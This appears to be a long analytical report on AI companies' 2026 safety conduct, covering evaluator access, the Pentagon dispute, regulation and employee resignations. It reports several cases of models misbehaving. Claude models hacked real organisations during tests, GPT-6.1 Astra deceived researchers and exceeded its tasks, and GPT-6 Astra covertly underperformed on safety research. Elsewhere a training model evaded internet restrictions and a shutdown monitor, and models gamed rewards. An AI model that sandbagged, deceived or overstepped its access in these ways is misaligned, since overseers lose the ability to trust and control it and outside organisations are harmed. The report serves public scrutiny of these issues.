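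The public did not wait long for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in September. The hold on the largest run is better evidence of sincerity than the two-week pause. OpenAI kept the hold after some research had resumed because it wanted more evidence that its models would behave as intended, a goal that goes beyond repairing a security hole.

### The promise of lasting access for evaluators

The August investigation lasted only six days. The "employee-like access" that Altman promised outside evaluators on September 12 could be much more burdensome for the company, because evaluators who stay can find problems it hasn't chosen to show them.

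OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, described the terms for Apollo. It will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

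These rights are useful, but employees have more. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI answered that no standards for such work exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

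Mowshowitz thought people should welcome the programme, since nobody had forced OpenAI to start it, but should also say plainly that it fell short of Altman's promise. That seems right, because a small pilot is a reasonable start, but OpenAI could have said when the fuller access would follow. OpenAI had also damaged confidence in October by firing three safety researchers, one of whom had been its technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators. It denied that the firings were about safety concerns.

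### Anthropic's own incidents that summer

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its records for anything similar. Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during hacking tests. Anthropic and its testing partner had mistakenly left the models with internet access while telling them they had none. In the worst case, a model obtained credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of a company's data. A month later, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described what Anthropic had changed.

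| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest incident | Break-ins in July, after warning signs in May | April |
| How the company found out | Connected its own security alert with Hugging Face's disclosure | Reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI's disclosure |
| Time from finding out to telling the public | One day | Six days |
| What it paused | Reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks; its largest run for longer | Some hacking tests; higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks |
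| Outside review | METR and Redwood Research, published in August | METR, still at the planning stage in late August |

Anthropic could more easily have stayed silent, because the two organisations it had managed to reach by the end of July had not noticed the break-ins and might never have discovered them if Anthropic had not told them. But OpenAI's disclosure had made silence riskier for every other company, because a later leak would have looked much worse. In August Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked an outside system, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026).

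Anthropic also judged itself too leniently at first. In July it called its incidents "otherwise quite different" from OpenAI's and closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values. This was partly fair, since Claude had used an open connection and had usually mistaken the real systems for part of the exercise. But in all four runs of the worst case, the model recognised that the system was real, and this did not make it stop. By the end of August the company accepted that the incidents also reflected two faults in the models, which had reasoned towards convenient conclusions and pursued narrow tasks recklessly.

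Texas congressman Greg Casar (2026) told Amodei that Anthropic's answers to his questions about the incidents were "insufficient". Anthropic had not given him the logs he wanted or said how many times in the past year a model it was using internally had acted outside its authorised limits. That number would reveal more about Anthropic's safety than a detailed account of three incidents it had chosen to describe.

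In mid-August, Axios contrasted OpenAI's pause with Anthropic's statement that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some of its own training, so the difference was smaller than it had looked. Neither company stopped developing new models.

### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

In September, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model due to launch in October. The company confirmed that the model had failed to meet its safety standard (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Citing the Wall Street Journal, Gangwar (2026) wrote in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model had tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and had gone beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had expected it to be much better than its predecessor at working without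 human help.

When OpenAI cancelled the model, it lost the money it had spent developing it and the sales it might have made. But it had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more GPT-6 models the week before, so its customers already had something new, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A company that cared only about profit might also have cancelled the model, because a model that deceives people and exceeds its permissions is a bad product. If it deleted a customer's files, for example, OpenAI could lose the customer and face a lawsuit.

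On the other hand, OpenAI could have released the model with a warning and tried to fix it later, as software companies often do. The decision shows that by September 2026 its safety tests could stop a launch. That was far from clear in 2025, when it released GPT-4.1 without a system card. The decision leaves open what OpenAI would do with a model that behaved well for customers but endangered other people.

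### Admissions against a company's own interest

Courts tend to trust a statement more when it harms the person making it, because people seldom invent damaging facts about themselves, and the same reasoning applies to companies. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. Staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI described the work as safety research and about 16% when described as research into making models more capable. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour, and the company did not find the exact cause.

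OpenAI deserves more credit for this than for its July disclosure. No victim was about to expose the finding, and it concerned a model that customers were already using. The admission was also awkward for a company that hopes AI will help make AI safe. In the model's defence, OpenAI said that the drop accompanied the model's ethical doubts, and that an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of these tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors.

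Anthropic similarly admitted in its August account that it had accidentally trained models on their chain of thought, the written reasoning they produce before answering, in a fraction of its training runs. Developers try to avoid this because it can teach a model to hide its real reasoning. Anthropic also said that its staff had wrongly dismissed some automated warnings about faulty training tasks, so those tasks stayed in use too long. In February it had thrown away three days of training after a model learned to game its rewards, and in April it had stopped all changes to its training tasks for about a month to fix them.

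Both companies deserve full credit for honesty about the facts they disclosed, but less for honesty in general. Outsiders can't tell how many other findings a company has kept back, and a few frank admissions could make people trust it about those too. Anthropic also presented its account in its own favor, arguing that its spending on better training tasks had probably prevented worse incidents. Publishing a fault is also a much smaller sacrifice than withdrawing the model that has it, and OpenAI kept GPT-6 Astra on sale. Still, if the public punishes every admission, companies will make fewer of them.

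### Military work and the dispute with the Pentagon

Several companies gave up their bans on military use when doing so was profitable. OpenAI removed its general ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024. That November, Anthropic began offering Claude to American defence and intelligence agencies through the data company Palantir, and Meta opened its Llama models to such agencies. In February 2025 Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons, which it had made in 2018 after staff protests. By that summer the Pentagon had awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

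Google argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together. A company can sincerely hold that view, and refusing the work might only send it to a less careful supplier. But the bans cost the companies little while the Pentagon was buying little from them, and they did not last once the Pentagon wanted to buy more. The bans are therefore poor evidence that a company will keep a principle when a large customer objects to it.

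Anthropic refused to let the military, a large customer, use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that it allow every lawful use. Amodei refused, saying that current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an enemy might sabotage military systems.

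Hours after Trump's order, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Altman said the agreement respected the same two principles, but it allowed all lawful uses and relied largely on existing law and policy to rule out other uses, which protects people only as long as the law and policy stay the same.

In August a federal court in California found that one designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On September 25, however, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the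 case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November. If the ruling survives, any company that wants to keep some control over how the military uses its models will have to expect the same treatment.

Anthropic gave up government revenue under a direct threat, without knowing how its other customers would react. This is probably the clearest evidence from any of these companies that it will accept a loss to keep a safety commitment, but the limits it kept cover only two uses. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute acknowledged both limits and still criticised the company's "questionable military engagements", citing a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed many civilians. If the military used Claude to help people choose targets there, neither limit would have forbidden it. The dispute therefore counts heavily in Anthropic's favour for someone mainly worried about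 machines killing without human control, but not for someone who opposes all military AI.

### Public calls for regulation and positions on actual bills

A company's position on a particular bill is more informative than its support for regulation in general, which commits it to little. In May 2023 Altman suggested to the US Senate that the government should license the most capable models. California's Senate Bill 1047, in 2024, was milder. It would have required developers of very expensive models to write safety plans, submit to yearly audits and be able to shut their models down. OpenAI opposed it, arguing that such rules should be federal and that the bill might drive companies out of California. In 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous.

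Google and Meta also opposed the 2024 bill. Anthropic at first offered to support it only if legislators removed parts that would have let the state act before any harm occurred. It argued that the science was too young for detailed rules and that liability for disasters would work better. After legislators amended the bill, Amodei wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, but he did not fully endorse it. The governor vetoed the bill.

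Musk supported the bill, but his company xAI has scored poorly on the Future of Life Institute's index and sued in 2025 to block a California law on disclosing training data. His support for one strict bill was therefore a poor guide to how xAI would behave.

Anthropic endorsed California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in 2025, saying it would prefer a federal law but that AI development would not pause until one passed. OpenAI asked California to treat companies as compliant if they had already accepted similar federal or European rules, to avoid different rules in every state. Anthropic's endorsement was useful, but the company gave up fairly little by making it, because it already did most of what the bill required and the law would create new work mainly for its rivals.

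Political donations are another sign of what a company's leaders want. Greg Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a fund that campaigns for a single national AI law and against some supporters of state regulation. Meta set up a political fund in California. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that backs candidates who favour AI safety rules.

The Future of Life Institute also complained that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI took positions on legislation that did not match their reassuring words. It collected its evidence before Anthropic's draft federal bill leaked in October 2026, so it did not consider that bill. Anthropic had called in June for an international mechanism to pause AI development. Its draft would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and would not have required outside evaluators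 to have a licence. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026) reported that safety advocates thought the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. It may have wanted a bill that could pass a reluctant Congress, and a modest law would be better than a strict bill that failed. But a company that expects to compromise can ask for more in its first draft. The leak shows that Anthropic's private proposals also need checking against its public ones, even though it has supported regulation more consistently than its main rivals.

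### What costly acts cannot show

A company can benefit from the publicity its restraint attracts. In April 2026 Anthropic revealed that its Claude Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for almost two decades. It let only selected partners use the model, although outsiders gained access anyway. Anthropic gave up sales to everyone else, but the announcement advertised how powerful its technology was. Tom's Hardware (2026) suspected that the marketing was "deliberately fearmongering for attention", although it thought the model could do real good. Similarly, when Anthropic defied the Pentagon, its Claude app topped Apple's American download chart within days.

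This doesn't prove that Anthropic acted for the publicity. A company can do something for good reasons and still benefit, and Anthropic couldn't have been sure the public would side with it against the Pentagon. Sacrifices a company makes quietly are more convincing. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped work on most new features. It described these changes in August, months after it had made most of the sacrifice, though by then it also had incidents to explain. Outsiders will never hear of some quiet sacrifices, so the public record probably overstates how much of companies' restraint is for show.

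A company's choice between safety and business in one case also does not predict its choice in the next. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* pointed out that Anthropic dropped its pause commitment on the same day in February that news of Hegseth's demands broke. His demands concerned a different promise, and Anthropic had defended the change on other grounds, so the timing alone is weak evidence that he caused it. Two days later, however, Amodei refused to give up the two military limits.

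Longer delays also put more of a company's business at risk. OpenAI's pause in August lasted two weeks, and in November Anthropic planned to hold back its next model for six weeks. A company can recover from delays that short before many customers or investors leave. If a model needed another year of work to make it safe, its developer might lose customers and investors, and no leading company has yet shown what it would do in that situation.

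## What employees said when they resigned

Some employees of these companies warned the public about them when they resigned. They had seen things that outsiders cannot see, and many gave up good jobs, but much of what they said was not about things they had seen.

### Conduct, forecasts and values

A resignation statement can contain three kinds of claim. Some claims describe conduct the person saw at work, such as a manager refusing a safety team the computing power it needed. Outsiders can check these against documents or other witnesses' accounts. Other claims forecast what the company will do later, for example once a rival has overtaken it. Outsiders can examine the reasoning behind a forecast immediately, but they have to wait to see whether it comes true. The third kind expresses a disagreement about values or strategy, such as whether the company should exist, and people can disagree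 about this even when they agree on all the facts.

People who resign tend to mix up different kinds of criticism, often in one sentence. "This company is reckless" could mean that managers skipped a safety test, that they would skip one under pressure, or that nobody should be building the kind of AI the company builds.

Several of the statements mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as a highly autonomous system that does most economically valuable work better than people. The table sorts nine departures by the main claim in each.

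| Person | Role and time there | Stated reason | Main kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo (April 2024) | Governance researcher at OpenAI; about two years | Had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of AGI | Forecast |
| Jan Leike (May 2024) | Co-leader of OpenAI's Superalignment team; about three years | Safety had lost out to products | Conduct |
| Miles Brundage (October 2024) | OpenAI's senior adviser on AGI readiness; over six years | Wanted to publish more freely | Conduct |
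| Steven Adler (announced January 2025) | Safety researcher at OpenAI; four years | The race to AGI is a risky gamble | Forecast |
| Mrinank Sharma (February 2026) | Head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research team; over two years | Found it hard to let values govern actions | Values |
| Zoë Hitzig (February 2026) | Research scientist at OpenAI; two years | Advertising will erode OpenAI's rules | Forecast |
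| Caitlin Kalinowski (March 2026) | Hardware and robotics leader at OpenAI; over a year | The Pentagon agreement | Values |
| Jacob Coxon (September 2026) | Researcher at Anthropic; four months, after working at OpenAI | Both companies are racing to superintelligence | Forecast |
| David Robinson (October 2026) | Led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team; three and a half years | OpenAI's working culture is too hasty | Conduct |

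### Departures from OpenAI in 2024 and 2025

Leike made the best-known accusation about conduct when he left OpenAI, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, 2024). He also said that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune's anonymous sources supported this claim, saying the team never received the 20% it was promised. Some of these sources may have been his colleagues, so their accounts are better evidence that the team lacked computing power than that OpenAI neglected safety elsewhere.

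John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who took over much of Leike's work, gave a very different account when he too left for Anthropic three months later. He wrote that OpenAI's leaders had been very committed to investing in alignment research. Both men may have been right about what they saw, since Leike's resignation had embarrassed OpenAI and given it good reason to treat his successor better.

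Kokotajlo said he left because of what he expected to happen, and he refused to sign an exit agreement that would have stopped him from criticising OpenAI. In August 2024 he also described the company's conduct, telling Fortune (2024) that staff who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI faced a "chilling effect" and that the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was appropriate. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

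Brundage supported part of this when he left two months later. He wrote that OpenAI's limits on what he could publish were too tight, although he thought it reasonable for a company to have some. He was not pursuing a grievance, which makes him a useful witness. Obsolete's *End of an Era* reported that he also thought OpenAI was not ready for AGI, but he said the same of every other developer and of the world, and he expected OpenAI's leaders to agree. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) treated him as one more loss in a series, which groups a friendly critic with Leike.

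Adler left in November 2024 and explained why in January 2025. He called the race to AGI a very risky gamble, according to Fortune (2025). He argued that even a developer that wants to be careful will speed up if others cut corners. Coxon made much the same argument twenty months later.

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 partly supports Kokotajlo's forecast. The missed warnings before the Hugging Face breach fit the forecast, but the training pause and the cancelled model count against it. He was forecasting the period around AGI, so these events are at most an early test.

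### Sharma's letter and Hitzig's warning about advertising

Sharma resigned from Anthropic in February 2026 with a two-page, footnoted letter in which he warned that "the world is in peril". Tech Brew's *One exit after another* reported that he was worried about several connected crises, of which AI was only one, and that he planned to study poetry. The closest he came to criticising Anthropic was to write that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* noted that he did not specify why he was leaving.

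Sharma's letter did not name a decision or a person, so Anthropic could neither confirm nor deny what he had seen. Later that month the company dropped its pause commitment. As head of a safety team, Sharma might well have known about the change in advance, but the timing alone is weak evidence that he had it in mind when he wrote. The letter is good evidence that a senior safety researcher was unhappy, but readers can infer little from it about what Anthropic did.

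Hitzig, who resigned from OpenAI in the same week, gave a far more specific reason in an essay for the New York Times. The company had begun to put advertisements in ChatGPT. People tell the chatbot things they would tell few others, and she called the record of what they say an "archive of human candor". OpenAI said that it would label the advertisements and that they would not influence the chatbot's answers. Hitzig mainly predicted that such rules would not last, because advertising "creates strong incentives to override its own rules". She compared OpenAI's path to Facebook's.

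This is a better forecast than most because it includes a cause and outsiders can partly check it. They can compare OpenAI's advertising rules from year to year, as they do with safety frameworks. It would be much harder to tell whether an advertiser had influenced an answer. The end of OpenAI's ban on military work gives her forecast some support, but the advertisements were new when she left, and the kind of pressure she described would take years to build.

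### Jacob Coxon's forecast

Coxon was 27 and worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, when it learns from an enormous amount of text. He had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic earlier in 2026 because Anthropic had a reputation for caring more about safety, according to Philbrick (2026). On September 8 he announced his resignation in seven posts on X, which reached more than 100 million people overnight. The journalist Casey Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, wrote in *The AI safety vibe shift* (2026) that the posts made little impression on him at first, because people had left Anthropic over safety before. The posts drew more attention when a senior researcher still at Anthropic publicly agreed with them.

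Some readers thought Coxon had seen more than he had. Fortune ran the Associated Press report, Huamani's *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), under a headline that said he had spent three years at Anthropic. He had spent four months there, and three years at his two employers combined.

Coxon wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly" and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI that far surpasses people and can make itself more capable. In an interview the next day, published as Axios' *Scoop*, he said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he was worried about what would come next. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he said, or skip steps in overseeing the models.

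Coxon's first-hand evidence was mostly about what his colleagues believed. He wrote that people building AI sincerely thought it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives and senior researchers who sounded measured in the press expressed fear in private. He thought many people at OpenAI had not fully absorbed how much was at stake. He said people at Anthropic had, but believed they had to get there first because no one else would act responsibly.

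Anthropic's documents support Coxon's account of its reasoning, since the company gave much the same argument for dropping its pause commitment. His claim about OpenAI is harder to check because it generalises about what many people think, and two colleagues on different teams could honestly disagree about it.

His forecast follows from that reasoning. If each company believes its rivals are less careful, each will think it dangerous to fall behind. Safety checks take time, so the people who run them will come under pressure to do less. Coxon also described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could make it easier to justify pressing on.

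The argument is plausible, but "have to" is too strong. Pressure gives a company more to lose by being careful, but the company can still choose to be careful, as Anthropic did with the six-week delay it announced in November 2026. A law binding every developer, or an agreement between them, would reduce the pressure.

However, Anthropic had admitted in August that warnings had been dismissed and agents had gone unmonitored, though nobody has shown that competition caused these lapses. Coxon may have considered them mistakes, which would be consistent with what he told Axios, or he may have been too far from the decisions to judge. Someone who trains models for four months has little chance to see how executives decide on a release, so his seeing no compromise is only weak evidence that there was none.

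Coxon's claim about the speed of the race has held up better. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that, on the day he resigned, OpenAI told reporters it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra on August 28. That was ten days after OpenAI had announced its pause. According to *AI #193* (Mowshowitz, 2026), by early November Anthropic had added a warning to its share filing that it "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. The warning supports Coxon's claim about how fast the work is going, but it doesn't establish whether Anthropic is doing that work irresponsibly.

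Coxon's one hopeful judgement was that the Hugging Face attack had made it more realistic for American companies to agree on a slower pace. Within weeks Amodei had called for the industry to slow down and Altman had backed him. In November OpenAI's leaders proposed their capability limits, though the proposal was still far from an enforceable agreement.

The rest of his statement was about values and strategy. He wrote that the final stage of the race was a gamble that "should not be launched from a private company's Slack", and suggested that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that Amodei replied, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him," and published a plan under which Anthropic would keep building. If Amodei meant it, the two men mostly disagree about what a company should do once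 it accepts the danger, and inspecting Anthropic's records could not settle that disagreement.

#### The shares he gave up and the shares he kept

Coxon told Axios that Anthropic employees have to stay for six months before any of their shares vest, and he left two months short. The company was preparing to go public at a valuation that Nolan reported could approach $2 trillion. Someone who only wanted attention could have waited until November, collected the shares and then posted the same thing. Giving them up is therefore evidence that he was sincere, though people who dislike a new job also leave early and lose their shares.

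He kept his OpenAI shares, which gave him a financial interest in a competitor of Anthropic. But this does little to explain what he said, because he criticized OpenAI at least as harshly as Anthropic, and the ban he had in mind would probably have lowered the value of shares in both companies.

His sacrifice also has no bearing on whether his forecast is right. Coxon knew a great deal about training models, but he had no special record of predicting how executives behave when a rival is catching up.

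### David Robinson's argument about safety culture

Robinson was much better placed to observe his employer. He helped draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of frontier models, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). On October 3, 2026, he published an essay in The Atlantic, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 noted in *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏* that he was still advertising for an editor to work on safety transparency on September 10. His decision to resign may therefore have been quick.

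An OpenAI safety leader who had helped write the company's rules described his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices. But he wrote that "as the company sprints from one launch to the next," it was failing to take the care he thought necessary. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) described his complaint as being about culture rather than a missing rule.

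#### Why trial and error might stop working

OpenAI usually releases a system, watches for problems and strengthens the safeguards when any appear, a method it calls iterative deployment. This approach produced ChatGPT, and Robinson accepted that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", as Constantin reported in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026).

His objection, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 summarised it in *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), is that a company that relies on learning from its failures must fail periodically, and that each failure can do more damage as models become more capable. A company could therefore make fewer mistakes and still become more dangerous. For example, if each new generation of models fails half as often as the last but each failure does three times as much harm, the expected harm rises by half with every generation.

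Robinson quoted Paul Christiano, who had just joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and had warned of a real risk that rapid progress would very soon lead to an irreversible loss of control. If Christiano is right, Robinson argued, developers have to get things nearly right the first time, because at some point a failure could be too severe to allow another try.

He thought that AI companies should learn from nuclear power plants and busy airports, which rely on several layers of backup and slow, careful planning so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote. As far as he knew, in three and a half years at OpenAI he had not met any colleagues with practical experience of keeping aircraft, reactors or the financial system safe. He also wanted a new science of alignment before anyone built much more capable models, partly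 because today's models may behave better when they detect that they are being tested.

The comparison with nuclear power is limited because engineers can calculate what a reactor will do if a pump stops, and nobody can do that for a large AI model. A company that planned for years without releasing anything might be wrong in ways it had no chance to discover. Aviation became safe partly because investigators studied crashes and airlines changed what they did. This is the best argument for iterative deployment, and it depends on small failures coming before large ones and resembling them closely enough to learn from. Robinson partly answers this argument by demanding new science, since he did not think planning alone would be enough.

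#### The evidence for his account

Robinson pointed to the attack on Hugging Face and to a failure that followed it. After OpenAI strengthened its safeguards, a model in training got around its internet restrictions. The monitoring system alerted staff but failed to shut the model down automatically, and staff stopped the run two and a half hours later, according to 华尔街见闻. OpenAI reported this failure itself, so the basic facts are not in dispute.

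Both failures happened during testing or training, before any release, so releasing models more slowly would not have prevented either. That makes them poor examples of what is wrong with iterative deployment. They fit his wider complaint much better, because an alarm that only alerts people to a problem is a single layer of protection, and a nuclear plant would have had another behind it.

If his claim about his colleagues' backgrounds were false, OpenAI could easily refute it by naming the people he had missed. Its statements to Reuters and Bloomberg, as The Express Tribune and Constantin reported them, did not address this claim. OpenAI said it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. It also said "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down".

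In its defence, OpenAI could point out that it had paused training in August and had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra only days before the essay appeared. The pause is a weak reply to Robinson, because the company stopped after something had gone wrong, which is how trial and error works. The cancellation is a better one, because OpenAI acted before the model reached customers. But a safety check can work on one model even if the company is moving too fast in general, and Robinson had seen twelve launches.

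Robinson also observed that people inside OpenAI were too busy sprinting to think about major changes, and predicted that pressure for safety would therefore have to come from outside. The August pause and the cancellation are weak evidence against this prediction, although both came after the Hugging Face attack had put the company under heavy outside scrutiny.

Online sceptics focused on Robinson's money. 凤凰网 described readers who wanted everyone who resigns on grounds of conscience to disclose how many shares they own and have sold. One suggested that the essay was a stunt to promote OpenAI's stock market listing. Others replied that people without savings can't afford to speak, and that having money doesn't make a person's statements false. Disclosure would be sensible, but if Robinson did own shares, an essay calling the company's culture broken was unlikely to raise their price. Other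 employees could also check his factual claims.

### People who left on good terms or changed employers

Angry resignations get far more attention than friendly ones, so the best-known cases are a biased sample. Two of xAI's co-founders, Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, left amicably in the same week as Sharma and Hitzig. Tech Brew reported that half of the company's founding members had left, and that Musk implied he had pushed the two men out. Their friendly farewells reveal little about safety at xAI, because they may have been content with it or may have had other reasons to stay on good terms with the company.

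Kalinowski resigned after OpenAI made its agreement with the Pentagon. Gizmodo quoted her as having "deep respect for Sam and the team", but she thought OpenAI should have deliberated more about domestic surveillance and weapons that kill without human authorisation. Her complaint about haste was a claim about OpenAI's conduct, separate from the values question of whether to sell AI to the military at all. Altman largely conceded it when he said that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

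Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left OpenAI in 2025 after about a year, published a warm account of working there. He thought everyone he had met was trying to do the right thing, and that more people worked on safety than outsiders supposed, mostly on practical problems such as abuse and self-harm. He also described with some pride how his team had built and launched Codex, a programming tool, in seven weeks. He and Robinson would probably disagree about whether OpenAI is careful enough, but they agree about how fast it works, so that part of Robinson's account doesn't depend on the word of a disappointed employee.

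People who move between frontier developers can compare two companies from the inside. Leike, Schulman and Coxon all went from OpenAI to Anthropic, which suggests that some well-informed people thought Anthropic was the better place for their work. But they chose Anthropic before they had seen much of it, and they gained a financial interest in the company, or the prospect of one. Coxon joined because of Anthropic's reputation and left after four months. Safety specialists have also moved from Anthropic to OpenAI, which hired Dylan Scandinaro in February 2026 to lead its work on preparedness, the job of anticipating severe harms from its models.

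## Contracts, dismissals and laws that affect who speaks

Few people who leave an AI company criticise it when they resign. Some of their colleagues signed contracts that forbade criticism, and others kept quiet to protect a job or a large holding of shares. The public therefore hears from a filtered sample and can't infer much from everyone else's silence without knowing what they would have risked by speaking.

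### OpenAI's exit agreements

Most people who join an AI company sign a confidentiality agreement. It forbids them to reveal secrets, such as the design of an unreleased model, but they can still say they think the company is reckless. A non-disparagement agreement forbids such criticism, even if every fact behind it is already public. A former employee who has signed only a confidentiality agreement can warn others, though perhaps without giving the evidence.

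Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to disparage the company or tell anyone they had made that promise. Those who refused to sign, or later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested shares. Vested shares are supposed to belong to the employee, so OpenAI was threatening to take back pay that people had already earned. OpenAI could also prevent former employees from selling their shares. The shares did not trade on any exchange, so owners could sell only when OpenAI arranged a sale, and the company's documents let it exclude people from those sales.

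Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign when he left in April 2024. He estimated that the shares he was risking were worth about $1.7 million, some 85% of his family's net worth. Even then he was not completely free to speak, because the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining still applied.

In the comments on *openai fallout*, a blog post about the affair, one reader was shocked that apparently nobody before Kokotajlo had refused to sign, and blamed greed. Another asked who would pay millions of dollars for the right to post criticism that hardly anyone would read. The second reader better understood why the agreements worked. An employee who spoke would bear the whole cost, while the public would get most of the benefit, so even an employee who thought the public should know might sign.

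Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, reported the terms on May 17, 2024, the day Jan Leike published his criticism of OpenAI. Altman replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares. He said that the provision allowing it to do so should never have been in its documents, and that he was embarrassed not to have known about it. Vox then published company papers from 2023 that contained such a provision and carried his signature. His signature is good evidence that he approved the terms, but not that he had read them closely or knew how his staff used them.

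Within a week, OpenAI dropped the clause from its standard exit papers. It told former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares and was releasing them from the promise, unless the promise was mutual. Piper later wrote that she was quite confident OpenAI had widely retracted the agreement. As far as she knew, some people who had signed before 2019 got no email, but those who asked were able to get released.

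The exception for mutual agreements matters because senior people are the most likely to have them. Piper gave Ilya Sutskever as an example. When he left in May 2024, he said he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI that was safe and beneficial. The public learned of his memo accusing Altman of lying only after Musk's lawyers questioned Sutskever under oath, and a private contract can't prevent such questioning. His warm farewell was clearly a poor guide to what he had once thought of Altman, though he may have changed his mind between writing the memo and leaving.

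### Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic had also used non-disparagement agreements. In July 2024, co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company had routinely included them in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States, but had never tied them to vested shares. Anthropic had started removing the terms on June 1, two weeks after the Vox report. It now let people say they had signed, and it promised not to enforce the agreements against anyone who raised safety concerns.

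Anthropic's terms were less coercive than OpenAI's, since an employee who turned down severance lost a bonus rather than pay they had already earned. But the terms kept the same kind of information from the public, and the timing of the change suggests that OpenAI's embarrassment prompted it. The promise, which Anthropic later wrote into its Responsible Scaling Policy, covers only safety concerns, so a former employee who wanted to say that executives had misled staff about the company's governance might not be sure that it applied.

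The Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. The best-known case at Meta is that of Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook. In March 2025, Meta persuaded an arbitrator to order her to stop promoting her memoir because of a severance agreement she signed in 2017. She left years before the current competition in AI, but Meta's AI researchers could see how their employer treated a critic.

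### The Right to Warn letter

The "Right to Warn" letter, published in June 2024, made four requests of AI companies. Eleven of its thirteen signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, one worked at Google DeepMind, and one used to work there. The four who still worked at OpenAI all signed anonymously.

| What the letter asked for | What companies have done |
|---|---|
| No agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and no loss of vested pay for making it | OpenAI dropped its standard clause; Anthropic promised not to block safety concerns |
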